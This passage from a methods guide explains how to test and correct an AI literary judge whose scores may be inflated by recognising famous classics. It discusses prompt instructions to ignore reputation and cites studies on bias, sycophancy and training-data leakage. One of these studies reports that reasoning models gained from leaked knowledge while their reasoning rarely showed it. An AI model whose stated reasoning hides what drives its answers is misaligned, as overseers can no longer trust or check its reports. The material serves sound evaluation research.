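| Both groups lose equally, but recognition stays high | Nothing yet | Recognition may be adding points to both versions | Alter the passages more, or use a different method |
| Famous passages lose less | Recognition lowers scores | The alteration damaged the obscure passages more | Check whether the effect comes from books with bad reputations |
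| *d* is positive, but *D* is near zero | The judge likes something that recognised passages share | The altered versions still benefit from unstated recognition | Offer the judge a choice of four authors for each altered passage |
| The interval for *D* includes both 0 and 0.5 | The test is too small | | Add new pairs and authors |

If the next test in the first row leaves doubt, researchers could plant a reputation in an open model, though the result would apply only to that model.

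### After a failed test

Subtracting a point from every classic that the judge recognises would not reliably correct the scores, because one point is only an average and the effect probably differs from book to book. A classic that had gained nothing would end up a point too low, while one that had gained much more than a point would keep most of its advantage.

The committee could instead exclude recognised classics. That would leave only ten of its 46 classics, probably among the less famous, and a judge may still recognise some of those without naming them. The claim would have to narrow from "as good as the classics" to "as good as these ten books". The committee should publish the recognition rate for each author so that others can see what it left out.

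The committee would do better to use the model only to compare the entries with one another. None of the entries has a critical reputation, but some of the entrants may, so the committee should run the recognition checks on the entries too. It also needs to show that the model and blind readers rank a sample of entries similarly, because the test with classics didn't measure that.

The committee can then use human readers for the comparison that the model failed. Suppose the model reduces 600 entries to 12, and readers compare these with 20 classics. With three extracts from each book and 50 ratings per extract, the committee needs 4,800 ratings, or ten from each of 480 readers. It should also have readers rate a random sample of the entries that the model rejected, to check whether good novels were among them.

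### Telling the model to ignore reputation

The easiest remedy is to add "Ignore the author's reputation and judge only the text" to the prompt. The evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed, and none of it comes from literary judging.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 520 descriptions of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each description gave the person's race and gender. They compared the models' answers with those they gave when these details were missing, using the log odds of "yes" against "no":

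| Instruction | Average distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance from the blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups but moved the answers further from what the models would have said without the information. The method that worked let the model send the question without those details to a fresh copy of itself and see the answer. A literary judge can't do this with a passage it recognises, because the prose itself is the identifying information.

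*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore what they learned in training when told to. Nine models were asked to forecast events as if it were the start of 2023. They did better on events whose outcomes they could have learned in training than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the news covers those events heavily. If the same is true of books, the instruction will work worst for the most famous ones.

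The questions about earlier and later events may have differed in difficulty, which could explain some of the gap. So Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average error score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, had 0.204, although the two performed similarly on events that happened after both models' training data ended.

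The models' reasoning gave little sign of the problem. Among the models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning did not mention anything after the stated date, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes a prompt that has the model first recall what it knows. The prompt reduces leakage but, according to the paper, "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

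The best evidence for instructions comes from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They added invented academic citations to wrong answers and asked models to choose between these and plain correct answers. A warning about this bias raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma 4's from 51.0% to 74.8%. The questions were factual, and the misleading citations were on the page, where the model could discount them. Yin and colleagues say the method still needs testing on creative writing.

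Their test also couldn't detect overcorrection, because the citations were always attached to the wrong answer. A judge that distrusted every citation would have got full marks. A literary judge that overcorrected would mark down Morrison's work because it recognised her as the author.

The committee should therefore repeat the whole test with the instruction in the prompt. Suppose the average *D* falls from 0.7 to 0.3, with a 90% interval of 0.0 to 0.6, and scores for the obscure originals fall by 0.4. The instruction seems to reduce the effect, but not enough for the judge to pass. It has also made the judge harsher towards texts with no reputation, which would affect the entries. If the committee tries several wordings and keeps the best, it needs new pairs for the final test, because that wording may have done well partly by luck.

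### A checklist for reading someone else's study

- Which version of the model did the researchers test, with what prompt, and were search and memory off?
- How many different texts and authors did they use? Ignore the number of runs until you know this.
- Did blind readers rate the famous and obscure texts, and did they answer the same question as the model?
- Did the researchers check recognition in separate sessions, for the altered texts as well as the originals?
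- Could anything else have changed along with recognition, such as quality, length or layout?
- Was there room on the scale for scores to rise and fall, and did the judge mark down texts that were clearly worse?
- If the study reports no effect, does its interval rule out an effect large enough to matter?
- If it relies on a regression, how reliable are the human ratings?
- If the researchers told the judge to ignore fame, did they measure what the instruction did?
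- Does the study recommend the judge's comments as well as its scores? Those need separate checks against the page.
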